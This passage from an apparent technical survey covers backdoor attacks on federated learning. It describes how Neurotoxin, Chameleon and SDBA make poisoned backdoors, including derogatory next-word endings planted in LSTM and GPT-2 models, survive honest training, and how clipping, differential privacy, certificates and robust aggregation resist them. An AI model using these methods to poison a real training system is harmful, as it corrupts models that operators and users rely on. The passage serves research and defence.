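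*Silent Killer* (2023), another study of centralised training, also plots how often its optimised trigger succeeds without poisoning, as a baseline. Its attack leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled. Optimising the patch raised success by an average of 45.8 points over the same attack with an unoptimised patch, but that gain includes the patch's adversarial effect as well as any improvement in the backdoor.

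The A3FL experiments vary the number of malicious clients from 1 to 20 and do not include a run with none. Nguyen and colleagues report a baseline without an attack, with a success rate of 9.5% on CIFAR-10, and take it to mean that the clean model has no backdoor, but they do not state which trigger they applied. With ten classes, a trigger that had no effect would be expected to succeed about this often, and the rate is hard to reconcile with a generator that fooled an unpoisoned model 85% of the time.

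#### Indirect evidence

Defences that remove most malicious updates can roughly substitute for a control without any. In one CIFAR-10 test, Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, and it removed more than 80% of them. The fixed pattern's success rate fell to 12.2%, but A3FL still reached 60.5% and IBA 100%. These results would be expected if much of A3FL's and IBA's success did not depend on malicious updates, although the remaining updates may have been enough to plant a backdoor that needed only a small change to the model.

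Under Krum, however, IBA's success rate was only 27.1% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on MNIST. If the generator could fool any clean model, rejecting the malicious updates should have made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low rates to heavy fluctuations in the global model under Krum, which make it hard for the generator to adapt. That is plausible, but it also means that these perturbations do not transfer reliably from one version of the model to the next, and that poisoning might be what makes them reliable.

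Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, raise the same doubt about earlier attacks. They argue that a trigger resembling an adversarial perturbation may push inputs across a decision boundary without creating a separate backdoor task that can withstand honest updates. They instead search for the trigger that changes the model's output on an image the most. This trigger is still an adversarial perturbation, but the search does not aim at the target label, so the poisoned training has to teach the model to associate the trigger with that label. The same control would show how much difference this makes.

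### The clipping error in A3FL's code

Dao and colleagues found an error in the published A3FL code. The code limits the pixel values of poisoned images to the range from −2 to 2, but they state that valid inputs must lie between 0 and 1. The trigger search could therefore choose values that no real image can contain. When they corrected the range, the attack became significantly weaker, though they give no figure for the drop.

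How serious the error is depends on how the code prepares its images. If it subtracts the mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, as many programs do, CIFAR-10 values run from roughly −2 to 2, and the limits would be about right. But Dao and colleagues report a clear drop after their correction, so the original results need to be repeated with a trigger that can exist in an ordinary image file. The 99.75% success rate with one malicious client is the most doubtful result. The benchmark's 96.9% does not confirm it, because that attacker controlled ten of the 100 clients.

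### Coordination and computing time

In the A3FL experiments, an honest client makes two passes over its data per round. A malicious client makes 40 more passes to optimise the trigger, and each optimisation step needs gradients from two models. When several malicious clients take part in a round, one computes the trigger and the others wait for it before poisoning their data. A server that drops slow clients could therefore exclude the malicious ones.

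IBA's generator needs between 3 and 10 passes per update, depending on the data set. If the attacker has several clients, each trains a generator and they average the parameters, so they need their own communication channel. Dao and colleagues warn that training until the generator reaches its success threshold could hold up the round. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the generator can train between rounds, even when the server has not sampled the client. This avoids some of the delay, but the generator would then be training against an older global model. Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with a 64-core processor and a GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card, so an attacker limited to a compromised phone would probably have to run the computation elsewhere.

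After training, the attacker must also insert the trigger digitally before the image reaches the classifier. With IBA, it must run the generator on every image it wants the model to misclassify.

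## How long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves

A backdoor helps the attacker only if it is still there when someone uses the model. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) attacked a next-word predictor for 40 rounds with ordinary poisoning, then let honest clients continue training alone. The backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24, although nobody had tried to remove it. An attacker who may lose access to its clients therefore has to plant a backdoor that ordinary training will not erase.

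### Why honest training erases backdoors

Zhang and colleagues explain why backdoors fade with a model in which the backdoor depends on a single weight. Suppose the attacker has raised that weight from 0.50 to 0.53. In later rounds, some honest clients send updates that lower it because a lower value fits their own data better. If these updates lower the weight by 0.002 per round, the backdoor is gone after 15 rounds, even though no honest client has seen a triggered input. If the main task doesn't use the weight, honest training tends to change it little, and the backdoor can survive.

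A real backdoor involves many weights and may not fade steadily. The car backdoors on CIFAR-10, for example, weakened soon after the attack and then partly recovered. But the underlying cause of fading is ordinary catastrophic forgetting.

Some honest data do much more damage than others. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, planted a backdoor by model replacement that made a CIFAR-10 classifier label cars in front of striped walls as birds. They then removed one kind of image at a time from the honest clients' data:

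- Without the other car images, the backdoor lasted much longer. Dai and Li call such images interferers, because they share the poisoned images' original class. They look similar but carry a different label, so training on them pulls the poisoned images back towards "car".
- Without the bird images, the backdoor faded sooner. Images of the target class are facilitators: by training on birds, honest clients keep reinforcing the features that the model now associates with the poisoned images.
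- Removing any other class made little difference.

Neurotoxin tries to avoid the weights that honest clients change, and Chameleon tries to make honest images work in the attacker's favour.

### Measuring persistence

Researchers usually measure persistence by a backdoor's lifespan. If $t_0$ is the last round with a malicious update and $\kappa$ is a threshold, usually 50%, then

$$\text{lifespan} = \max\{t : \text{ASR}(G^{t_0+t}) > \kappa\}$$

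where ASR is the attack success rate of the global model. Zhang and colleagues describe this in words as the first round in which success drops below the threshold, but the formula gives the last round in which success is above it. For a backdoor that dips and recovers, the two can be far apart. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, one edge-case backdoor had an average success rate of only 2.8% at the end of the attack but a lifespan of 133 rounds, which makes sense only if it became stronger again after the attackers had left.

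Lifespan is also different from success during the attack. These are the results for the fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark:

| Aggregation | Success at the end of the attack | Lifespan in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 263 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 127 |
| RFA | 81.0% | 70 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 30 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 |
| Median | 59.5% | 6 |

Under FoolsGold, the backdoor was much stronger than under FedAvg when the attack ended, but it disappeared in about a ninth of the time. On FEMNIST, the backdoor had both the higher success rate and the longer lifespan under RFA, so success rate and lifespan do not predict each other. Dao and colleagues trained for 300 rounds after the attack, so the 299-round lifespans they recorded for A3FL and IBA under FedAvg on CIFAR-10 are minimums.

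### Timing and choice of trigger

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that model replacement works better, and the backdoor lasts longer, when the global model is close to convergence and honest participants' updates mostly cancel out. An attacker loses little by waiting for this stage if the operator keeps training the model after deployment. But some participants may start using the model before it has converged, so even a short-lived early backdoor could do harm.

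In the single-shot attack on the next-word predictor, a backdoor's wording also affected how long it lasted. Backdoors faded sooner if the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving", or if the attacker's chosen ending was a fairly rare word, such as "Jeep", though "like driving Jeep" still worked for more than 20 rounds. The most durable backdoors combined an unusual trigger with a common ending. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that common triggers often appear in honest clients' text, so training on that text overwrites the backdoor, while the network overfits to unusual triggers.

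The structure of the model supports this explanation. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, make up 94% of its weights, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger words are rare, most updates from honest clients do not change those words' embeddings. Edge-case attacks rely on much the same effect with rare images.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, a technique from research on catastrophic forgetting that penalises changes to weights that matter for an earlier task. It did not improve their results, but lowering the attacker's learning rate did.

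### Neurotoxin

Neurotoxin is meant to make any trigger last longer, including common phrases. It relies on the observation that a small number of weights account for most of the length of an honest update. The malicious client does the following:

1. It obtains the previous round's combined update, for instance by subtracting one global model from the next, and uses it as a forecast of what honest clients will change in future.
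2. It ranks the weights by the size of their change and marks the top $k$ percent.
3. It trains on poisoned data, but sets the gradient of every marked weight to zero before each step.
4. It sends the resulting update, which leaves the marked weights as they were.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, always with norm clipping. Their main task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts with an LSTM and 8,000 clients, ten of them sampled per round. The attacker taught the model derogatory endings for sentences about nationalities, skin colours, and roads in various places. The following lifespans are for ordinary poisoning and then Neurotoxin with $k = 5$:

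| Subject of the sentences | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationalities | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| Skin colours | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Roads | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

Backdoors planted with Neurotoxin lasted longer than those from ordinary poisoning in every case, from 9% longer to six times as long. But attacking for more rounds also made backdoors last much longer. For the sentences about skin colours and roads, backdoors from 100 rounds of ordinary poisoning outlasted those from 40 rounds of Neurotoxin.

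Masking reliably makes a backdoor last longer only when the attacker masks a small share of the weights. With 80 rounds of attack, masking 1%, 3% or 5% of them extended the lifespan of all three backdoors. At 15%, two of the three faded sooner than with no mask, and at 45% the lifespans were 6, 1 and 16 rounds. The masked weights, which are the ones honest clients change most, are presumably also useful for learning the backdoor, so a large mask leaves the attacker too few useful weights to train.

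Neurotoxin helped most with difficult triggers. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the trigger about skin colours from three words to one, the lifespan of a backdoor planted by ordinary poisoning fell from 78 to 32 rounds, while that of a Neurotoxin backdoor barely changed, from 123 to 122. Neurotoxin also worked in larger rounds, raising the lifespan from 56 to 154 rounds when each round had 100 clients and one of them was malicious for 150 rounds.

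In their image experiments, Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 512 pictures of one class as another, without adding a trigger. Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's lifespan from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100. The researchers also measured curvature, which is how sharply the error on the backdoor task rises when the weights change. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 899 after ordinary poisoning and 210 after Neurotoxin, so honest updates of the same size should do less damage to a Neurotoxin backdoor.

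The method added little durability for film reviews or for GPT-2, a transformer with about 120 million parameters. Ordinary backdoors already lasted well in GPT-2, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to clean by further training. The comparison with the LSTM is slightly unequal because the attack began at round 0 for GPT-2 and at round 2,000 for the LSTM.

They describe the attacker as weak because its 40 malicious updates are only about 0.2% of all the updates in training. But during the attack, the attacker supplies one update in ten, in consecutive rounds. If the server sampled clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 800 of the 8,000 clients to have an average of one selected per round.

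### Chameleon

Chameleon changes how the model represents the poisoned images. Most image classifiers consist of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a final classifier that assigns a label to it. If a striped-wall car has an embedding close to those of other cars, every honest car image works against the backdoor. Chameleon moves it close to the birds in three steps:

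1. The malicious client mixes poisoned images with ordinary ones, including both interferers and facilitators.
2. It trains only the encoder, using supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. The poisoned cars carry the label "bird", so they move towards the birds and away from the cars.
3. It freezes the encoder, trains the final classifier in the usual way and sends the whole model, whose architecture has not changed.

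The loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\left(\beta_i\,p_{ij}\right)\quad\text{with}\quad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P_i$ is the set of the $n_i$ images with the same label. The ratio $p_{ij}$ is large when image $i$ is closer to image $j$ than to the rest. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest images. The weight $\beta_i$ is greater than 1 for images with the target label and 1 for all others, and Dai and Li intend it to draw poisoned images closer to the facilitators. It cannot do this in the printed formula, where $\beta_i$ is a constant factor inside a logarithm and so adds a constant to the loss without changing the gradient. Backdoor lifespans varied with $\beta$ in the experiments,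 so the code probably applies it differently.

Dai and Li used 100 clients, ten per round, with norm clipping and one malicious client in every round of the attack. The attack lasted 230 rounds for the car backdoors and 150 for a CIFAR-100 backdoor that made bicycles on a black background count as castles. They compared Chameleon with ordinary poisoning, Neurotoxin and Anticipate, an attack that takes future honest updates into account during training:

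| Backdoor | Chameleon | Best of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars in front of striped walls | 1,106 | 283 |
| Cars with racing stripes | 264 | 70 |
| Bicycles on a black background | 661 | 229 |

Racing stripes vary in colour and position from car to car, which makes it harder to give all the poisoned images similar embeddings. Backdoors triggered by pixel patterns also faded sooner when the dots moved around than when they stayed fixed.

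Chameleon's advantage over Neurotoxin depended on how evenly the data were spread across clients. The bicycle result comes from fairly even data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. At 0.5, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 261 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 230. At 0.2, Chameleon's lasted 393 and Neurotoxin's lasted 214. When the data are uneven, a malicious client may have few images of the original and target classes, so Dai and Li let it draw on a small extra collection of images. An attacker without such a collection would probably do worse.

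### Later attacks on text and video

In *SDBA*, Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) apply masking to selected layers of language models. They first poisoned one type of layer at a time to see which could carry a backdoor. In an LSTM, poisoning the layer that processes each incoming word implanted the backdoor easily, but it soon faded. Poisoning only the layer that carries context from one word to the next could not sustain a backdoor, but poisoning both layers made it last longer. The best combination masked 80% of the first layer's gradient entries and none of the second's. In GPT-2, the best target was the first half of each feed-forward block.

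The SDBA paper tested attacks on next-word prediction with Reddit data, using one malicious client among the ten in each round. On an LSTM, after 100 rounds of attack, the backdoor lasted 36 rounds with ordinary poisoning, 118 with Neurotoxin and 166 with SDBA. These figures count the rounds until backdoor accuracy fell below 3%, when the backdoor had almost disappeared. On GPT-2, with 30 rounds of attack and a 50% threshold, the lifespans were 355, 391 and 565 rounds, respectively. The paper's formula counts lifespan from the start of the attack, but its text counts from the end. The text must be right, because otherwise ordinary poisoning would have faded during the 100-round LSTM attack.

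On GPT-2, the backdoor lasted longest without masking the largest gradient entries within the chosen layer, so SDBA's advantage on that model must come from the choice of layer. In a large model, honest training may change each weight so little that avoiding the most heavily updated ones makes no difference.

Wang and colleagues claim the longest-lasting backdoor. Their task-separation attack searches for the trigger that changes the model's output the most. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 model defended by FLAME, with unevenly distributed data, and removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds. The backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds, although it is unclear whether that count includes the 400 rounds of attack. Adding the same trigger search to Neurotoxin and A3FL also made their backdoors last longer.

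Two things weaken this result. The experiment, like those on other optimised triggers, had no control to show how well the trigger works without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also describe their Neurotoxin baseline as updating only the top 5% of parameters. If these are the weights that honest clients change most, the baseline does the opposite of the original method, and its backdoor would probably fade quickly.

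In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested masking on a system that looks for crimes and accidents in surveillance video. Four clients, representing separate agencies, trained on 1,520 videos. The malicious client held 38% of the videos and labelled incidents filmed in low light as normal. It attacked either continuously or only in some rounds, which the researchers call a sparse attack. They report that under FedAvg, the success rate of sparse attacks stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack ended.

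That figure is the total number of rounds with success above 25%, consecutive or not. Success was at least 50% in only two or three rounds, so by the usual definition these backdoors hardly lasted at all. The same paper also reports that success took an average of 120 rounds to fall below 25% and stay there. The two figures can't both come from the same success curve, so the second probably comes from a smoothed one. A detector without a backdoor will also miss some incidents in the dark, so a 25% rate is not necessarily evidence that a backdoor survived.

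Kaur and colleagues did not test an attack without a mask, so it is unknown how much masking contributed. Their mask is also much stricter than Neurotoxin's. It keeps only the 5% to 25% of weights that change least, whereas Neurotoxin worked best when it kept at least 95%.

### Do the special methods beat ordinary poisoning?

Since several of these papers use Neurotoxin as a baseline, they also show how it does in other hands:

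| Test | Threshold | Ordinary poisoning | Neurotoxin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, LSTM (Choe and colleagues) | 3% | 36 | 118 |
| Reddit, GPT-2 (Choe and colleagues) | 50% | 355 | 391 |
| Striped-wall cars, ResNet-18 (Dai and Li) | 40% | 215 | 221 |
| Striped-wall cars, ResNet-34 (Dai and Li) | 40% | 13 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 bicycles (Dai and Li) | 50% | 133 | 112 |
| Faint noise over the whole image (Dai and Li) | 50% | 40 | 60 |
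| Pixel pattern effective on some classes only (Dai and Li) | 50% | 627 | 949 |

The gain on the LSTM is clear, but on GPT-2 and the semantic image backdoors it is small or negative. On the last two backdoors in the table, Neurotoxin lasted about one and a half times as long as ordinary poisoning. These researchers were promoting rival attacks and may not have tuned Neurotoxin carefully, but the method may also work better on an LSTM. Honest clients leave many of the LSTM's embeddings unchanged in any round, so a backdoor stored there is less likely to be overwritten, while every image a client trains on affects most of an image classifier.

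Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon on CIFAR-10 and found that both were less effective when each malicious client had its own data set. In the original experiments, the malicious clients all shared the same data. Clients with different data produce different Neurotoxin masks and different Chameleon encoders, so together their updates affect more of the network, including weights that honest clients often change.

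This finding limits which attackers could use the two methods, but it does not refute them. An attacker who controls the software on several phones could send the same poisoned data set to all of them if there is a channel for it, but one who can only influence what each device records could not.

Dao and colleagues also report that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data for poisoned training and testing. This is a more serious problem for the image results. If the attacker mislabels 512 pictures and the researcher measures success on those same pictures, a long lifespan may only mean that the network has memorised them. Ordinary poisoning had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two attacks could still hold, but the lifespans may not apply to new images.

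An attacker with enough clients may not need a special method to make a backdoor last. In the benchmark's text tasks, model replacement kept the backdoor's success rate above 95% during the attack and for all 200 clean rounds afterwards, on both the LSTM and a small transformer. On the LSTM, the rate fell by less than one point in the last 50 rounds. The LSTM's trigger, "pasta from Astoria tastes", is also the kind of unusual phrase that honest clients' updates seldom overwrite.

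### The server learning rate

The operator's settings also affect persistence. Dao and colleagues varied the server learning rate in attacks that used a fixed pixel pattern. A higher learning rate made the attack succeed sooner and more often, but the backdoor also faded sooner after the attack ended. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to plant but lasted longer.

A lower server learning rate makes a backdoor fade more slowly because the server multiplies each round's combined update by that rate. Suppose honest local training would undo a tenth of the backdoor's change to a weight in one round. At a rate of 1, the server applies the full correction, and half the change is gone after about 7 rounds. At 0.1, the server applies only a tenth of the correction, and halving the change takes about 69 rounds. The malicious updates shrink by the same factor, so an attack of fixed length also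 makes a smaller change to the weight.

Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. They tested only one kind of trigger on one aggregation rule, which is weak evidence for such a specific range, and the best choice depends on what the operator expects. A low rate is safer against an attacker who appears briefly, because little of the backdoor gets in, while a high rate is better if the attack is already over and honest training will continue long enough before anyone relies on the model.

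The rate also makes lifespans from different experiments hard to compare. On the benchmark's scale, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for images and about 0.96 for text, so the same number of rounds moved the model nearly ten times as far towards the honest clients' models in the text experiments as in the image ones.

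## Limiting each client's influence by clipping and noise

Model replacement needs very long updates, so a server can weaken it by limiting their length. In norm clipping, the server sets a bound $S$ and shrinks every longer update to that length before averaging:

$$\text{clip}(u_i) = u_i\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{S}{\lVert u_i\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here $u_i = L_i^{t+1} - G^t$ is client $i$'s update. Clipping keeps its direction and leaves shorter updates alone.

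Suppose the attacker's model $X$ lies 0.5 from the global model and $n/\eta = 100$. To replace the global model with $X$, the attacker scales its update by 100, to a length of 50. If the clipping bound is 5, the server shrinks the update to length 5, and the global model moves 0.05 towards $X$, a tenth of the way.

That is often too little for the backdoor to work, but an attacker who takes part again can cover another tenth of the original distance. If honest training undid none of this progress, the global model would reach $X$ after ten rounds, or in general after $\frac{n}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\lVert X-G^t\rVert_2}{S}$ rounds. Halving the bound $S$ therefore only doubles the number of rounds.

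In practice, honest training erases some of this progress. Suppose each round of honest training undoes a tenth of it. An attacker who takes part in every round still gets arbitrarily close to $X$, but one who takes part in every tenth round loses about 65% of its progress between attacks and never gets more than about 15% of the way. Under clipping, success depends heavily on how often the attacker takes part.

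### Tests on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues tested clipping against a backdoor that makes the model misread certain sevens as ones. They assumed that the attacker knows the clipping bound. The attacker trained with projected gradient descent to keep its model close enough to the global model for the scaled update to fit within the bound. With 30 clients per round, the scaling factor was about 30, so the attacker had to find a backdoored model within a distance of 0.1 from the global model when the bound was 3, and within 0.33 when it was 10.

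One attacker took part in every round, equivalent to attackers making up 3.3% of all clients. Bounding the length of each update at 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the bound of 3 seldom affected honest clients and kept the attacker's update from being much longer than theirs.

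Sun and colleagues then kept the bound at 5 and added a little Gaussian noise to every weight. This weakened the attack further without much harm to the main task. Noise damages both tasks, but honest clients' training in the next round repairs the main task and does less to restore the backdoor. The amount of noise is unclear, because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance while the plot's label gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.158, about six times as large.

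The attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients, both without a defence and with a clipping bound of 10. Under that bound, it did worse with 0.33% of clients malicious, or one malicious update every ten rounds, than with 3.3%. Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping considerably limits the known attacks, but expected that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better. The honest clients' correctly labelled sevens also helped the defence. Edge-case attacks later got past clipping.

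In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated the setup of Sun and colleagues and found that a clipping bound of 5 with noise cut backdoor accuracy to 16%. The defense worked less well on text. On Reddit comments, a bound of 10 left the accuracy of three backdoors at about 62%, 60% and 70%, and adding noise lowered the first two only to 57% and 55%. On tweets, backdoor accuracy was 43% with a bound of 15 and 35% with noise added. The bounds used on text were looser than the bound of 3 that had worked on digits, which may explain part of the difference.

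### Attacks that do not need long updates

Clipping has little effect on an attacker who sends updates of ordinary length. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues shows this clearly, because only its single-shot attack scales the updates. These are the attack success rates without and then with clipping:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-shot, scaled fixed pattern | 99.4% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 0.5% |
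| Repeated fixed pattern | 58.2% / 48.9% | 65.2% / 66.9% |
| Repeated split trigger (DBA) | 37.8% / 9.5% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| Repeated edge cases | 46.6% / 46.8% | 91.6% / 93.8% |
| A3FL | 96.9% / 90.0% | 60.1% / 64.7% |
| IBA | 100.0% / 100.0% | 97.6% / 98.0% |

Clipping eliminated the scaled attack and barely affected most of the others. The split trigger on CIFAR-10 was an exception, which Dao and colleagues do not explain. The attackers here controlled 10% of clients, three times the larger share in the digit experiments, so they did not need to make fast progress. Without an attack, clipping lowered main-task accuracy only slightly, to 73.3% from 74.8% with plain averaging.

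A tighter bound would slow the repeated attacks too, but it would also slow honest training. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in terms of how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones on average. Clipping and outlier detection work well against large deviations. But any such defence must accept some updates for the model to learn, so a malicious update with a small enough deviation will pass. They designed adaptive attacks on this principle and broke 13 existing defences with between one and four malicious clients out of 20. Their attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, which helps find weaknesses, but a compromised phone would know far less.

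### Choosing the bound

No single bound suits every system, because the length of honest clients' updates depends on the model, the data and the amount of local training. Lian and colleagues tuned the bound and the noise separately for each data set and model by checking clean accuracy after 300 rounds.

The server can instead derive the bound from the updates it receives. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) proposes shrinking every update longer than the round's median to the length of the shortest update. If five updates have lengths of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 and 50, the median is 1.8, and the last two shrink to 1.0. The attacker then gains nothing from scaling, but the client whose update had length 2.5 may just have had more data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against a median bound in their tests because it greatly reduced the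 global model's accuracy.

These defenses require the server to measure each update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates respect the clipping bound.

### Participant-level differential privacy

Clipping and noise are also the two main steps of differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. In the participant-level version, the guarantee covers everything a client contributes. Let $M$ be the randomised training procedure, and let $B$ and $B'$ be two groups of clients that differ by one member. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible models,

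$$\Pr[M(B)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B')\in E]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. To provide $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, the server clips each update to a maximum length of $S$, sums the results, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to every weight, and divides by the number of clients. The noise grows with $S$ because it has to mask the largest contribution any client can make. The privacy loss accumulates from round to round, so $\varepsilon$ has to cover the whole training run.

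Client-level differential privacy limits backdoors as a side effect. If one client could reliably plant a backdoor, anyone could tell from the finished model whether that client had taken part, which the privacy guarantee rules out. Suppose that honest training produces a model with a working backdoor with a probability of 1%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one malicious client can raise this to at most about 2.7%, whatever it sends.

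The protection weakens quickly as attackers are added, because $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$ clients. With five attackers, the limit in this example is $e^5 \times 1\%$, or about 148%, so it rules nothing out. The small amounts of noise in the digit experiments do not provide a useful guarantee even against one attacker. Naseri and colleagues point out that so little noise gives participants no reasonable privacy protection.

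Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement against participant-level privacy on their word-prediction task, with 1,000 participants per round. The server sends the clipping bound to all participants, so the attacker scaled its updates to stay within it. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round.

The lengths reported in the same paper make this threshold plausible. The update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" was 53.3 long at a scaling factor of 80, so its unscaled length was about 0.67. In a plain average of 1,000 updates, 50 attackers would each need to scale their update by 20, to a length of about 13.3. That is just within the bound of 15 that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used in their tests with noise. A single attacker would need an update about 670 long. The choice of words matters here too, because the updates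 for five of the ten trigger sentences exceeded the bound.

Lower bounds and more noise did stop the backdoor, but they also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Differences between the experiments may explain why a bound of 3 barely reduced accuracy on digits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success immediately after the malicious round, before honest training could erase any of the backdoor, and no honest client had examples that contradicted it. An attacker who wants 50 places in a random sample of 1,000 also has to control about 5% of all clients.

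In some systems, the clients add the noise themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that this does not constrain malicious clients and can hide the differences that detectors look for.

### Certified robustness

Experiments can only show that a defence stops the attacks someone has tried. A certificate is a proof that a prediction will stay the same under every attack within stated limits. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, developed a certificate for backdoors in federated learning. Their server clips the global model itself rather than the separate updates:

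1. After averaging, the server shrinks the global model's weights, taken together, to a maximum length $\rho_t$.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and sends the noisy model to the clients.
3. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model. The copies vote on each input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

The proof compares training with and without the attack. Because of the noise, each case produces a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. If the attack changes the training images only slightly, the two distributions overlap heavily, so a clear majority in the vote cannot change.

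For $R$ equally strong attackers, the certificate covers triggers $\delta$ that satisfy

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,a}\sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to each poisoned training image, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes. $L$ limits how much a change in the data can alter the gradient. The strength of the attack, $a$, is the product of the malicious client's weight in the average, its scaling factor, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the share of poisoned examples in each batch.

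The certified region is small. In the default MNIST experiment, one of 20 clients scales its update by 10 and poisons 5 of every 100 images. If the vote is 70% to 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. With black as 0 and white as 1, turning two black pixels white is a change of length 1.4, and a white 4-by-4 patch on a black background is a change of length 4. The trigger in the experiments had a length of only 0.1. With 20 equally weighted clients, full model replacement needs a scaling factor of 20, which would halve the radius.

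The assumptions are also restrictive:

- The loss must be convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression.
- All attackers act in the same round and behave honestly afterwards.
- The value of $L$ in the experiments applies only if the poisoned image keeps its original label. Backdoor attackers normally change the label, so the reported radii do not cover the whole attack.

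The full formula contains another factor, omitted above, that enlarges the radius with each later honest round. In theory, the radius grows without limit as training continues, but it did not grow in the experiments. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, but more precise arithmetic would hardly help because, with the MNIST settings, each round's factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-19{,}000}$.

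Participant-level differential privacy leads to a certificate that does not depend on the size of the trigger. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, prove robustness against a limited number of malicious clients, whatever those clients send. The idea follows from the definition of privacy. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ now be the probabilities, over all the randomness in training, that an unattacked model chooses the top and second class. If $\delta$ is negligible, $k$ attackers can at most divide $p_A$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $p_B$ by the same amount. The top class stays ahead as long as

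$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

With $p_A = 90\%$, $p_B = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the certificate covers two attackers. Stronger privacy adds noise, which makes the model less accurate and brings $p_A$ and $p_B$ closer together, so it does not always help. In the experiments, moderately strong privacy certified more predictions than very strong privacy. Uneven data across clients also reduced the number of attackers the certificate could tolerate.

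Both certificates compare an attacked model with an unattacked one on the same input, so they guarantee little against optimised triggers, which may fool the unattacked model as well. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers changes to the training data and the test input together. It combines randomised training with noise on the test image and calculates a joint guarantee from the privacy properties of each. The experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, use centralised training. A federated version would have to limit the number of malicious clients rather than the number of altered training examples, since one client can send any update.

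## Replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule

Clipping shortens long updates, but the server still averages them. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a method that gives outliers less influence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that if the server computes any fixed weighted sum, including an average, one malicious client that knows the other updates can dictate the result. The client subtracts the honest clients' contributions from the result it wants and divides by its own weight, which is the calculation behind model replacement.

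In the formulas below, the server receives updates $u_1,\dots,u_m$, of which at most $f$ are malicious. The combined update $A$ replaces the average, and the subscript $j$ refers to a single model weight.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately:

$$A_j = \text{median}\left(u_{1,j},\dots,u_{m,j}\right)$$

The trimmed mean removes a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the remaining set $U_j$:

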